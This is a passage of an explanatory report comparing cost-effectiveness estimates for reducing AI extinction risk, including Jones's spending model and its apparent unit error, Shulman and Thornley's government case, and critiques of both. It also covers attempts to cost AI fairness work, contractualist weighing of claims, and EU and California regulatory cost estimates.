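The same document describes its inputs as informed estimates rather than settled facts. It calls the division of extinction risk between AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons "genuinely uncertain", and says that small changes in it can move large parts of the allocation. It also describes tractability, or how far particular interventions reduce those risks, as an uncertain assumption. The AI fund's score is proportional to tractability. The team gives each uncertain input a range, but nobody has data to show where the range should lie.

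Rethink Priorities acknowledges that starting to discount optimistic outcomes at the 97.5th percentile is a judgement call, and that a different threshold would have given different results. This choice matters a great deal for the AI fund, whose March score depended heavily on outcomes above that threshold. The researchers say they are working on a fuller analysis of how such choices affect the recommendations.

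They also warn that grants can interfere with one another, especially in AI, where several funders try to influence policy in the same countries. One badly judged campaign could damage the prospects of the others, and the model does not capture this. Its treatment of diminishing returns also does not distinguish between a fund whose later grants are less likely to succeed and one whose later grants are more likely to backfire. The difference may not matter much for biosecurity, but the AI fund's risk-neutral score leaves so little margin between benefit and harm that a slightly higher chance of backfire could make the next grant harmful.

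## Charles Jones's estimate of how much a country should spend

Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, estimated how much a government should spend in total to lower the risk that AI causes human extinction, whereas a donor comparing funds has a fixed sum to divide. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he concluded that for most of the inputs he considered, a country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, which is more than $310 billion for the United States. His main estimates give no weight to future generations, so they do not rely on the vast future populations that dominate Rethink Priorities' scores.

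Jones compared the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many AI researchers think the risk from AI is larger. He also used the value of a statistical life to estimate how much to spend. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger arrives in 10 to 20 years, people could reasonably pay 5% to 10% of their income each year until then to avoid it.

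Those percentages are upper limits because they assume the money removes the whole risk. Jones built a model to allow for spending that removes only part of it.

### The risk curve

In the model, one person stands for the whole country. This person divides their income between consumption and AI safety. At the end of a ten-year period there is a single chance of extinction, and if humanity survives, the person lives out the rest of their life. Spending lowers the chance of extinction along this curve:

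δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| δ(x) | Chance of extinction when each person spends x | |
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% |
| φ | Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 |
| x | Each person's spending, as a share of income over the period | Chosen by the model |
| N | Number of people who spend, scaled to 1 | 1 |
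| α | Speed at which spending lowers the risk | Set through ξ |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate | 0.5 |

The last three satisfy αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ). At baseline, even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5%. Spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the risk that spending can remove, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

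Jones's version of tractability is the input ξ, which he sets at 0.5 without citing evidence. In his simulations, ξ can take any value from 0 to 0.99. He ended a July 2025 talk by asking what evidence there is on how well such spending works.

The person in the model keeps spending until the consumption lost with the last dollar is worth as much as the expected life it adds. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. He reduces this to about 120 years because an average 40-year-old will have lived a quarter of their remaining years by the time the danger arrives, and because he discounts the future by 1% a year. Each extra dollar is also harder to give up than the last. Someone who has halved their consumption values the next dollar four times as highly as before.

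### Results

At baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Case | Spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93% |
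| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Recommended spending can fall as effectiveness rises. It is lower when ξ is 0.8 than when ξ is 0.5, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible risk reduction.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

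Zero is the right answer when the first dollar spent brings back less than a dollar of benefit. Jones's approximate condition for this is

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where WTP, short for willingness to pay, is what people would give to remove all of the removable risk. At baseline that is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worthwhile. Without the approximation, the first dollar returns about $4.20. Making ξ or φ five times smaller, or the initial risk ten times smaller, brings the answer down to zero.

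### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

These results appear to depend on a mismatch of units. In the baseline plan, people pay 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, a total of 158% of one year's GDP. But in the model, they would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove *all* of the removable risk, and the plan removes only two-thirds of it.

The same mismatch appears in dollars. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person if the percentage is of GDP, or about $90,000 if it is of consumption. The 0.33-percentage-point fall in risk is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million.

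The cause seems to be that x means different things in different parts of the model. In the risk curve, x is a share of ten years' GDP, and a footnote in Jones's paper says that one year's GDP counts as x = 1/T. On the cost side, the paper values a life at 180 units, which is right only if a unit is one year's consumption. If a unit is ten years' consumption, a life is worth 18 units. The model therefore counts the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Solving the equations with this mismatch reproduces the published 15.8%, 7.2% and 5.9%.

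Counting the cost of all ten years of spending cuts the return on the first dollar from about $4.20 to $0.42, so the best level of spending in the baseline case falls to zero. The result is the same if x is a single payment out of one year's GDP, as Jones's later slides could suggest, because the cost is then right but the effect of the money is ten times too large.

The correction also affects the other cases. Of the 11 cases in the paper that ignore future generations, the one with ξ = 0.8 roughly breaks even and the rest give zero. By a rough calculation, the share of simulations that give zero rises from a third to about 85%.

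In the corrected model, spending is still worthwhile if the initial risk is higher or if future generations count. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the median answers in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year. At the baseline risk, counting one future generation makes it about 5%.

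This calculation uses only the inputs in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones kept the same inputs and simulation results in slides from August 2025, and the abstract of the final book chapter still says that at least 1% of GDP can be justified. Neither economist who formally discussed the paper raised the problem. One of them, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wrote the baseline spending as 0.16 × $86,000, or about $13,800 per person. That is one year's cost, and it looks well worth spending when compared with a benefit of $33,000.

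### How the curve's shape matters

The corrected baseline gives optimal spending of zero partly because Jones chose an exponential curve, on which the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth. Early spending does far more if the cheapest and most useful work comes first.

Jones also gives a simpler formula that does not depend on the exponential curve:

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

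Here s is the share of income spent, and the elasticity is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones multiplied an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption to get 1.8% of GDP. In the July slides, he used an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, which also give 1.8%. In August he went back to the first pair. Both pairs are lower bounds he thought plausible, and nobody has measured the elasticity.

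The simple formula has the same problem with units. It gives a total of about $1,000 per person, or $100 per person each year if a country spreads the spending over ten years. For the United States, that is $34 billion a year, roughly 30 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

The doubling rule used for individual researchers also has a constant elasticity, which is 0.074 for a 5% cut per doubling and about 0.007 for a 0.5% cut. With a risk of 1%, $2 billion already spent and a value of $10 million per life, the United States should spend about $150 billion a year in the first case and $24 billion in the second. Both amounts are far from zero, but they depend on an elasticity that is as much a guess as ξ.

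In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk to Stanford alumni, Jones (2026) settled on a figure in the same range, calling spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, "easy to justify". He also acknowledged in the slides that the simple calculation from the value of a life ignores how effective the spending would be. The 1% figure has been reported more widely. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, compared it with an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on existential risk from AI in 2024. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quoted Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

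Jones took leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to become a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic, according to the author note in a Chinese translation of his 2026 journal article. Anthropic first approached him after that article had reached proofs, so the 2025 paper came before any contact with the company.

### Asteroids and other objections

In *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agreed that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but doubted that the value of a statistical life shows what countries will pay to prevent extinction. Government agencies use that value for hazards such as car crashes, which kill people one at a time, so to apply it to extinction Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. People who pay for a safer car also get most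 of the benefit themselves, whereas a country that pays to make AI safer protects everyone else too.

Chevalier looked for a comparable case and found asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. Since 2015 the United States has paid for a programme to find and deflect them, and in 2022 its DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier estimated the implied value of a life in four steps:

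1. Without the programme, the chance of an asteroid that destroys the United States or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million per year.
2. The programme has perhaps halved that chance, which over ten years is a reduction of 12 in a million.
3. Across 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,100 lives in expectation.
4. The programme cost about $3 billion, on a generous count, so the country paid roughly $0.75 million per life.

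Jones's figure for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million a life, ten times Chevalier's. The gap is probably somewhat smaller, because about two-fifths of Chevalier's risk comes from asteroids that would destroy only a city, but the calculation treats them as if they would kill everyone in the country. Leaving them out raises Chevalier's figure to about $1.2 million a life, still a sixth of Jones's. Chevalier also guessed that the risk would be halved.

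Americans seem to support asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, only 9% thought NASA should not do it. Chevalier suggested that voters may value preventing extinction highly but cannot judge whether a government is spending enough to guard against a very unlikely event. Judging this would be even harder for AI, where experts disagree about the probability.

Countries can also let others pay for protection against shared risks. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States does, and most other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expected this problem to be worse with AI because developing AI is so profitable. If the United States funds alignment research, other countries can use the results for free. If it slows down its own AI companies, other countries may speed up and increase the risk. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies,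 none of which bears all of the risk it creates, and has suggested funding safety research with a tax on the specialised chips that AI runs on.

These are reasons to expect countries to spend too little, but they do not lower the amount worth spending. If anything they raise it, because Jones counts only the benefit to the people who pay, while a reduction in extinction risk protects the whole world.

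In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides for a meeting in summer 2025, Lashkari called the paper "admirably bold" but questioned almost every input. In the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent, whereas it is less clear what spending on AI risk would buy. Lashkari also said that surveys of AI researchers may suffer from framing effects and overconfidence, and quoted critics who consider the main survey slanted towards extinction. As another benchmark, he noted that the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change, where the trends are more predictable.

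Lashkari's most serious objection is to the idea that safety spending is separate from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast companies build AI and what they build. Some of AI's benefits would then arrive late or never, a cost that Jones's model does not count. Jones had studied that trade-off in an earlier paper on how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth.

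The model also assumes a single spending decision for a whole decade. Lashkari suggested that a government would learn about the danger over time and adjust, and that a government unsure of the odds might plan for the worst plausible probability instead of an average. Planning for the worst would favour more spending. Waiting to learn could favour spending less at first, unless safety work does the most good in the early years.

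Jones's model also leaves out the possibility that spending could increase the risk. In the forum discussion under *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), one reader noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. The reader feared that a sudden $100 billion a year could leave the world in more danger than no spending. That may be too pessimistic if the budget grows slowly, but a field with about 1,100 workers could not spend $100 billion a year without hiring many people who have never worked on the problem.

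Another reader objected that GiveWell's charities save lives for far less than $10 million each. That does not count against Jones's argument, because his argument is about how a government should treat its own citizens.

### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make a more cautious case for government spending. They argue that the American government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which they consider together. They use the same test that the government applies to road safety and pollution rules.

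Shulman and Thornley avoid arguments about future generations because voters would reject what those arguments imply. Someone who thinks the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad should accept huge sacrifices today, such as cuts to pensions and health care, for tiny reductions in risk. Voters could support a policy that costs them only about what their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

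They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined, these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world population is under 9 billion, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

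Their programme would cost an estimated $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion:

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, at the rate the 2023 federal budget requested | $176 billion |
| A network that monitors water and sewage for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
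| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

They assume the programme lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Each American's chance of dying falls by 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today.

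Several of these choices are deliberately pessimistic. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. With a medical standard of $100,000 per year of healthy life instead, and the 0.1-point reduction, the benefit is $412 billion. That is barely more than the cost, which leaves little room for overheads or for projects that go wrong.

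The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of possible worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe within the decade in at least one in every 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it probably is for the programme as a whole.

It is much less informative about AI. In their figures, AI accounts for more than half of the risk but at most about 3% of the spending, and they do not estimate how much of the 0.1-point reduction would come from the AI spending. They value that reduction at $646 billion, so $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000. On Jones's baseline curve, the same $10 billion would lower the risk by only about one in 900,000, or roughly $900 billion per basis point.

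The pandemic part of the programme would be worth funding even without the risk of an engineered plague that kills billions. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. The $10 billion for AI has no similar historical record to support it.

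*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's approach to the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament, which estimated much lower risks than Ord did. Even these forecasts imply quite high spending if there are sufficiently cost-effective ways to reduce the risk.

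## What has been costed in AI fairness work, and why so little

Work on AI ethics has no counterpart to Jones's model or Denkenberger's price per basis point. Effective altruists are the people most likely to have calculated one, and the EA Forum's *Near-term AI ethics* page lists about 70 posts from 2019 to October 2026. Several titles concern biased algorithms or hiring software, and two propose a problem with present-day AI as a cause worth funding, but none mentions an estimate of harm averted per dollar. One forum participant wanted people in near-term AI policy to set their priorities explicitly and quantitatively, but knew of nobody who had tried. A user who asked the forum in January 2020 which issues in short-term AI policy were most pressing got no reply. Foundations and legal charities may have unpublished estimates.

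Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the return per public dollar on algorithms used in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They divided the net benefit to society by the net cost to the government. The return was infinite in all four fields because the algorithms bring large benefits at no net cost. This is the return on using an algorithm at all, and nobody seems to have calculated the return on making one fairer. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, comes a little closer by comparing rules for algorithms with changes to markets and incentives. Gans argues that the second approach leaves people better off, but does not estimate the cost of either.

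Four other pieces of work cover part of the chain from money to people's lives.

### Fairness gained against accuracy lost

Engineers who make a model fairer often make its predictions worse. Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML*, turned this trade-off into a ratio:

cost-effectiveness = predictive performance lost ÷ fairness gained

They tested eight routine techniques on five public datasets that fairness researchers often use. For each dataset they trained one model without any technique and one with each, which made 45 models in all. They then averaged the ratio over four measures of performance and three of fairness, and recommended a technique if the result lay between −1 and 1. These are the results for four of the eight:

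| Technique | Income | Bank marketing | Violent crime | Reoffending | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating missing data from the other fields | 0.006 | −0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Duplicating records from the smaller class | 0.13 | No result | 0.31 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Penalising complicated models | 1.58 | −9.48 | −0.02 | −0.58 | −0.72 |
| Checking that small changes in the data do not change predictions | −0.14 | 30.07 | 2.84 | 0.09 | −1.83 |

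The ratio has a flaw that makes the recommendations hard to trust. A technique that lowers performance by one point and fairness by two has a ratio of 1 ÷ −2, or −0.5, which falls inside the recommended range even though both got worse. A technique that raises performance by one point and lowers fairness by two has a ratio of 0.5, which is also in the range. On the income data, none of the three fairness measures improved by a statistically significant amount, yet six of the eight techniques were recommended.

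The ranking also changed when the same researchers enlarged the experiment. In the first study, they judged mutation testing, the last technique in the table, notably less effective than the others. *Fairness on a budget, across the board* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) covered 5,940 experiments with more kinds of model and more protected traits. In those experiments, mutation testing was one of the better options, especially on the data about reoffending, credit and crime.

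"Cost" here means lost accuracy, not money, and no bank or court used any of the models. Converting these ratios to harm averted per dollar would require knowing how many people a lender scores, how many decisions the technique would reverse, how much a wrongly refused loan costs the applicant, and how much the engineers charge.

### What fairness costs a company

Other researchers did measure the cost in money, using a week of data from Digitec Galaxus, the largest online retailer in Switzerland. In their setup, a model predicts which visitors are about to leave without buying, and those visitors get a coupon. A wrong prediction either wastes a discount on someone who would have paid full price or loses a sale. The researchers priced both mistakes using typical industry profit margins.

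The ordinary model gave coupons to 91.5% of men and 83.7% of women. Changing borderline predictions until the two rates were almost equal raised the average cost of mistakes from $0.508 to $0.551 per visit, or 8.5%. Equalising men's and women's error rates instead of their coupon rates raised the cost by 9.1%.

About four-fifths of the visitors were men, so in every 100 visits, equal coupon rates give about one more woman a coupon, take coupons away from about two men and cost the retailer $4.30. That is close to a cost per person helped, but the researchers did not estimate what a coupon is worth to the woman who gets it. The retailer's loss also overstates the loss to society, because when a customer who would have bought anyway gets a discount, the customer saves exactly what the retailer loses. The sample was only 400 visits, and a missed coupon is such a small harm that the 8.5% is a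 poor guide to what fairness would cost an employer or a lender.

*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) counts benefits, but only those that go to the company. Its formula adds up the money a company gains or saves and the value of a better reputation and new capabilities, discounts later years, subtracts the investment, and divides the result by the investment. Three of the five authors worked at IBM and two at the University of Notre Dame.

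In one example, a company with revenues of $100 million spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risks. A year later it avoids a fine of 6% of revenue, the maximum under the proposed European AI Act. The $6 million saved is worth $5.4 million after discounting, so the return is 440%. Good publicity worth $500,000 raises the return to 485%. Spending another $300,000 so that the platform also saves $500,000 in software testing lowers the overall return to 385%.

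The example assumes that the company would certainly pay the largest possible fine without the platform and certainly avoid it with the platform. If the platform instead lowers the chance of the fine by 10 percentage points, the company loses 46 cents of every dollar it spends on the platform. It breaks even at a reduction of about 18.5 points. The authors acknowledge that their framework is "not backed by data".

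The formula leaves out the people an unfair system harms. A fine moves money from a company to a government, so avoiding one does not help a rejected applicant, and the company earns the same 440% whether the platform removes bias or only satisfies the inspectors. The authors also expect spending on bias to pay off mostly through reputation, which is harder to measure than fines. IBM's *Holistic Return on AI Ethics Framework Calculator*, an online version of the formula, includes a notice that users should also consider the effect on society.

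### A repaired health algorithm

The work most directly relevant to people's lives concerns an algorithm that helps American health systems choose patients for extra-care programmes. The manufacturer trained it to predict each patient's healthcare costs for the coming year. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they face more obstacles to getting treatment. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score.

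The researchers who found this in 2019 told the manufacturer, which confirmed it in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the algorithm to predict an index of cost and health instead of cost alone, without changing the data or the training process. This cut the gap by 84%, to 7,758.

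That number measures bias in the score, not patients' health. Estimating the health benefit would also require knowing how much a place in the programme improves a patient's health. Doctors also decide who joins, so a better score changes who gets a place less often than it might seem to. In the study's sample of about 100,000 patient-years, 1.3% of patients enrolled, and 19.2% of those were Black. Choosing patients by their predicted number of chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2%, a difference of about 130 of the 1,300 places.

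The estimate needs two more inputs, and both are invented here. Suppose that moving a place to a sicker patient averts a net 0.02 DALY, about a week of healthy life, and that the research cost $200,000. The change would then avert 2.6 DALYs in the sample, at $77,000 each. If the manufacturer made the same change for all 3.7 million patients, it would avert about 96 DALYs in a year, at roughly $2,100 each. That is far below the American medical standard of $100,000 per year of healthy life, but about 30 times the roughly $70 it costs to avert a DALY with bednets. A trial of the care programme could measure the health gain, and the manufacturer knows how many of its clients adopted the change.

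### Explanations for the gap

Few people have tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI fairness work, even though four inputs may be enough for some cases. One obstacle is that the harms have no common unit. A refused loan, a week in jail and a humiliating interview are bad in different ways, and many researchers avoid comparing them. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) gives the example of a well-known paper on bail. The bail paper showed that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, but it left the choice to judges and society.

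Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does so much harm that only people with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime should be detained, and that no existing risk tool can identify them. Another survey might produce different numbers, but this one shows that people can compare different kinds of harm when asked. Health economists make similar comparisons when they use DALYs.

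A deeper objection is that justice should not be added up at all. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, is sceptical of the whole method. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) characterises effective altruism by its "impartial calculations" and a "narrow view of human reason" drawn from economics and decision theory. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, reports the criticism that the movement is indifferent to rights and equality and relies too much on numbers. On this view, a court that jails people for crimes they have not yet committed wrongs each of them, and reducing the number jailed cost-effectively does not address the wrong to those still in jail.

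Part of this objection is aimed at a narrow version of cost-effectiveness analysis. *Cost-Effectiveness, Incompleteness, and Discrimination* (2022), an article on health care ethics, defines the method as a way to compare how efficiently different options pursue an objective, whatever the objective is. A funder could therefore give extra weight to people who are already badly off, or count the number of people whose rights a project protects. The World Bank describes a cost-benefit tool for choosing between justice projects that pays special attention to marginalised groups. The rest of the objection is that some rights should limit what a government may do, regardless of the results of the analysis. That is a reason not to use cost-effectiveness to decide whether to respect a right, but it does not help a donor choose between two groups that both defend it.

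Narayanan's own argument is more damaging to any estimate for bias audits, because it concerns the link between an audit and its effects. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks that the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Audits of hiring software are common, but they usually test whether the software treats groups equally, not whether it can identify good employees. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after they added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat men and women equally and still reject people for no good reason, so an estimate that counted a smaller gap between men and women as harm averted would be wrong.

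The effect of a score also depends on the people who use it. When Kentucky gave judges risk scores for defendants, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this. The argument is weaker for the health algorithm, whose score automatically flags the top 3% of patients for the programme, so changing the score does affect patients, even if doctors then alter the result. Narayanan also accepts that public pressure over discrimination has led some companies to fix or drop biased systems.

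Narayanan wants more cost-benefit analysis of automated decisions, including their financial costs. Researchers have studied the trade-off between accuracy and fairness far more than the cost of simple measures such as reaching out to more applicants, and Narayanan has seen few attempts to cost human oversight and appeals. One line of research that funders of fairness work could use compares spending on better predictions of who needs help with spending on helping more people. Under certain conditions, helping more people does more good, even though the cruder model misses some of the neediest.

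Funders' habits probably matter as well. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, report that foundations and governments increasingly ask for cost-effectiveness studies and randomised trials in health care, education and welfare. Those fields deal with justice too, so a principled refusal to price justice cannot fully explain why so little AI fairness work has been costed. AI ethics and AI safety have also learned to justify their budgets in different ways. Campos and Schiff trace AI ethics to philosophy, sociology, law-making and the study of technology in society, while the AI safety community grew up with people who prefer to settle moral questions by systematic calculation.

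Effective altruists do calculate cost-effectiveness, but they mostly assumed that the result for fairness work would be disappointing. *EA and tackling racism*, a forum post written after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, was about racism in general and not AI, but it drew comments on this point from people who made no estimates themselves. One commenter expected that "once you start crunching numbers" malaria nets would still be far more cost-effective than work in rich countries, but called a similar judgement about criminal justice reform a strong opinion, weakly held. Another had underestimated the impact of racism, probably because it is hard to compare work against it with GiveWell's charities. Others thought that racial equality is good in itself, or that discrimination wastes talent and makes countries worse at cooperating against global threats.

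The low expectations are reasonable for donations, because an American whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects is usually much richer than a family in Ituri. The invented figures for the health algorithm also support them. The claim that the field is less neglected than AI safety is weaker now. AI ethics once had more researchers and a large conference of its own, but Humanity AI's yearly budget is only about a tenth of Coefficient Giving's for AI safety. Effective altruists who care about the long-term future had another reason not to cost fairness work, because they expected any effect of near-term policy on later catastrophes to outweigh its immediate benefits. Rethink Priorities leaves AI ethics off the list of causes it compares, so the low expectation has never been tested with a calculation.

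### Weighing individual claims

People who distrust comparing projects by their total benefits can instead use contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Under contractualism, a decision must be justifiable to each person it affects, so a large number of trivial benefits cannot outweigh one person's serious claim to be helped. The strength of a claim depends on how much the person stands to gain and, in one common version, on the probability that the help will make the difference. Some contractualists add up claims, but only those comparable in strength to the strongest one. A funder can apply this approach by estimating how much claim strength each dollar satisfies, leaving out the claims that are too weak.

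The table compares three cases. The first uses GiveWell's figures for Ituri, where a net gives each additional child about a 0.8% chance of avoiding death. It counts 60 DALYs per child's death. The second is a $1 million grant for AI safety at Denkenberger's median of $250 million per basis point, with 40 DALYs per death. The third is an invented service that helps people appeal after an automated system has wrongly stopped their benefits. It costs $500 per person and succeeds half the time, and each success averts 0.1 DALY.

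| Project | Expected gain for each person, in DALYs | Cost per person | DALYs averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.5 | $32 | 0.016 |
| AI safety grant | 0.000016 | About a hundredth of a cent | 0.13 |
| Benefit appeals | 0.05 | $500 | 0.0001 |

Ranked by total value, the AI safety grant comes first, at eight times the value of bednets, and the appeals service comes far behind. But each person's claim on the grant is about 30,000 times weaker than the child's claim on a net, and a contractualist who ignores claims that weak would rank bednets first, appeals second and AI safety last. The claim of the person who lost their benefits is a tenth as strong as the child's, and whether that is close enough to the child's to count is a matter of judgement.

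Other contractualists would reject this treatment of AI safety. If a catastrophe happens, every victim loses as much as the child would, and it seems strange to tell them that their claims were too weak because the risk was spread evenly over everyone. Measuring claims in DALYs also leaves out wrongs that people in AI ethics care about. Someone whom a government wrongly accuses of fraud has a complaint against that government beyond the lost money. This may be a good reason for the government to pay for appeals even if bednets would avert far more illness, but it gives much less guidance to a private donor, who did not wrong anybody.

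### Budgets without estimates

Funders have to divide their money whatever they think of putting a price on justice. Suppose a foundation spends $1 million on audits that help 1,000 job applicants and another $1 million on lawsuits that help 200 people who lost their benefits. If it is content with that split, it is treating help for each person who lost benefits as worth at least roughly five times as much as help for each applicant. That judgement may be right, but nobody can check it unless the foundation writes it down.

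Narayanan draws on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom that both supports and limits this reply. Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract and discover what they value only by choosing between particular policies. If so, a foundation would learn little from fixing the price of an unfair rejection in advance. It would do better to compare two real grants, estimating how many people each would help and by how much, and see which one its staff prefer.

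Costing fairness badly is dangerous. Narayanan notes that opponents of regulation have long used cost-benefit analysis, because the costs of a rule are often easier to count than its benefits. Work on AI fairness already tends to count costs more than benefits. There is a figure for the Swiss retailer's extra cost, down to a tenth of a cent, but none for the value of a coupon to the women who had been missing out. A manager who compared the two would conclude that fairness only costs money.

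## Government cost estimates for rules on automated decisions

Many governments have to estimate the costs and benefits of a regulation before they adopt it. For AI ethics, these assessments are the closest official counterpart to a funder's cost-effectiveness estimate. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied its proposal for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), prepared for California's privacy agency, estimated the costs of a package of rules that included rules on automated decisions. Both assessments estimated the cost of the work companies would have to do, but neither put a monetary value on the unfair decisions the rules might prevent.

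### Hours times wages

The cost side follows one formula:

cost = number of businesses or systems × hours of work for each × hourly wage

The Commission applied it to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It estimated how long each requirement would take for an average system and multiplied the hours by the average wage in the information and communication sector:

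| Requirement | Cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the data | €2,763 | Supplier |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Supplier |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Only suppliers that do not follow standard practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 a year | The company using the system, where oversight is needed |

The first three rows total almost €11,000. Companies would do some of this work without a law, so the Commission cut the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. A few kinds of system would also need an outside check, at €3,000 to €7,500 each.

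To estimate the total cost, the Commission took the highest forecast of European investment in AI in 2025, €65 billion, and assumed that compliance would add 4% to 5%. It then assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk, which gives €100 million to €500 million. Legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, so that share was a guess, and the total is proportional to it.

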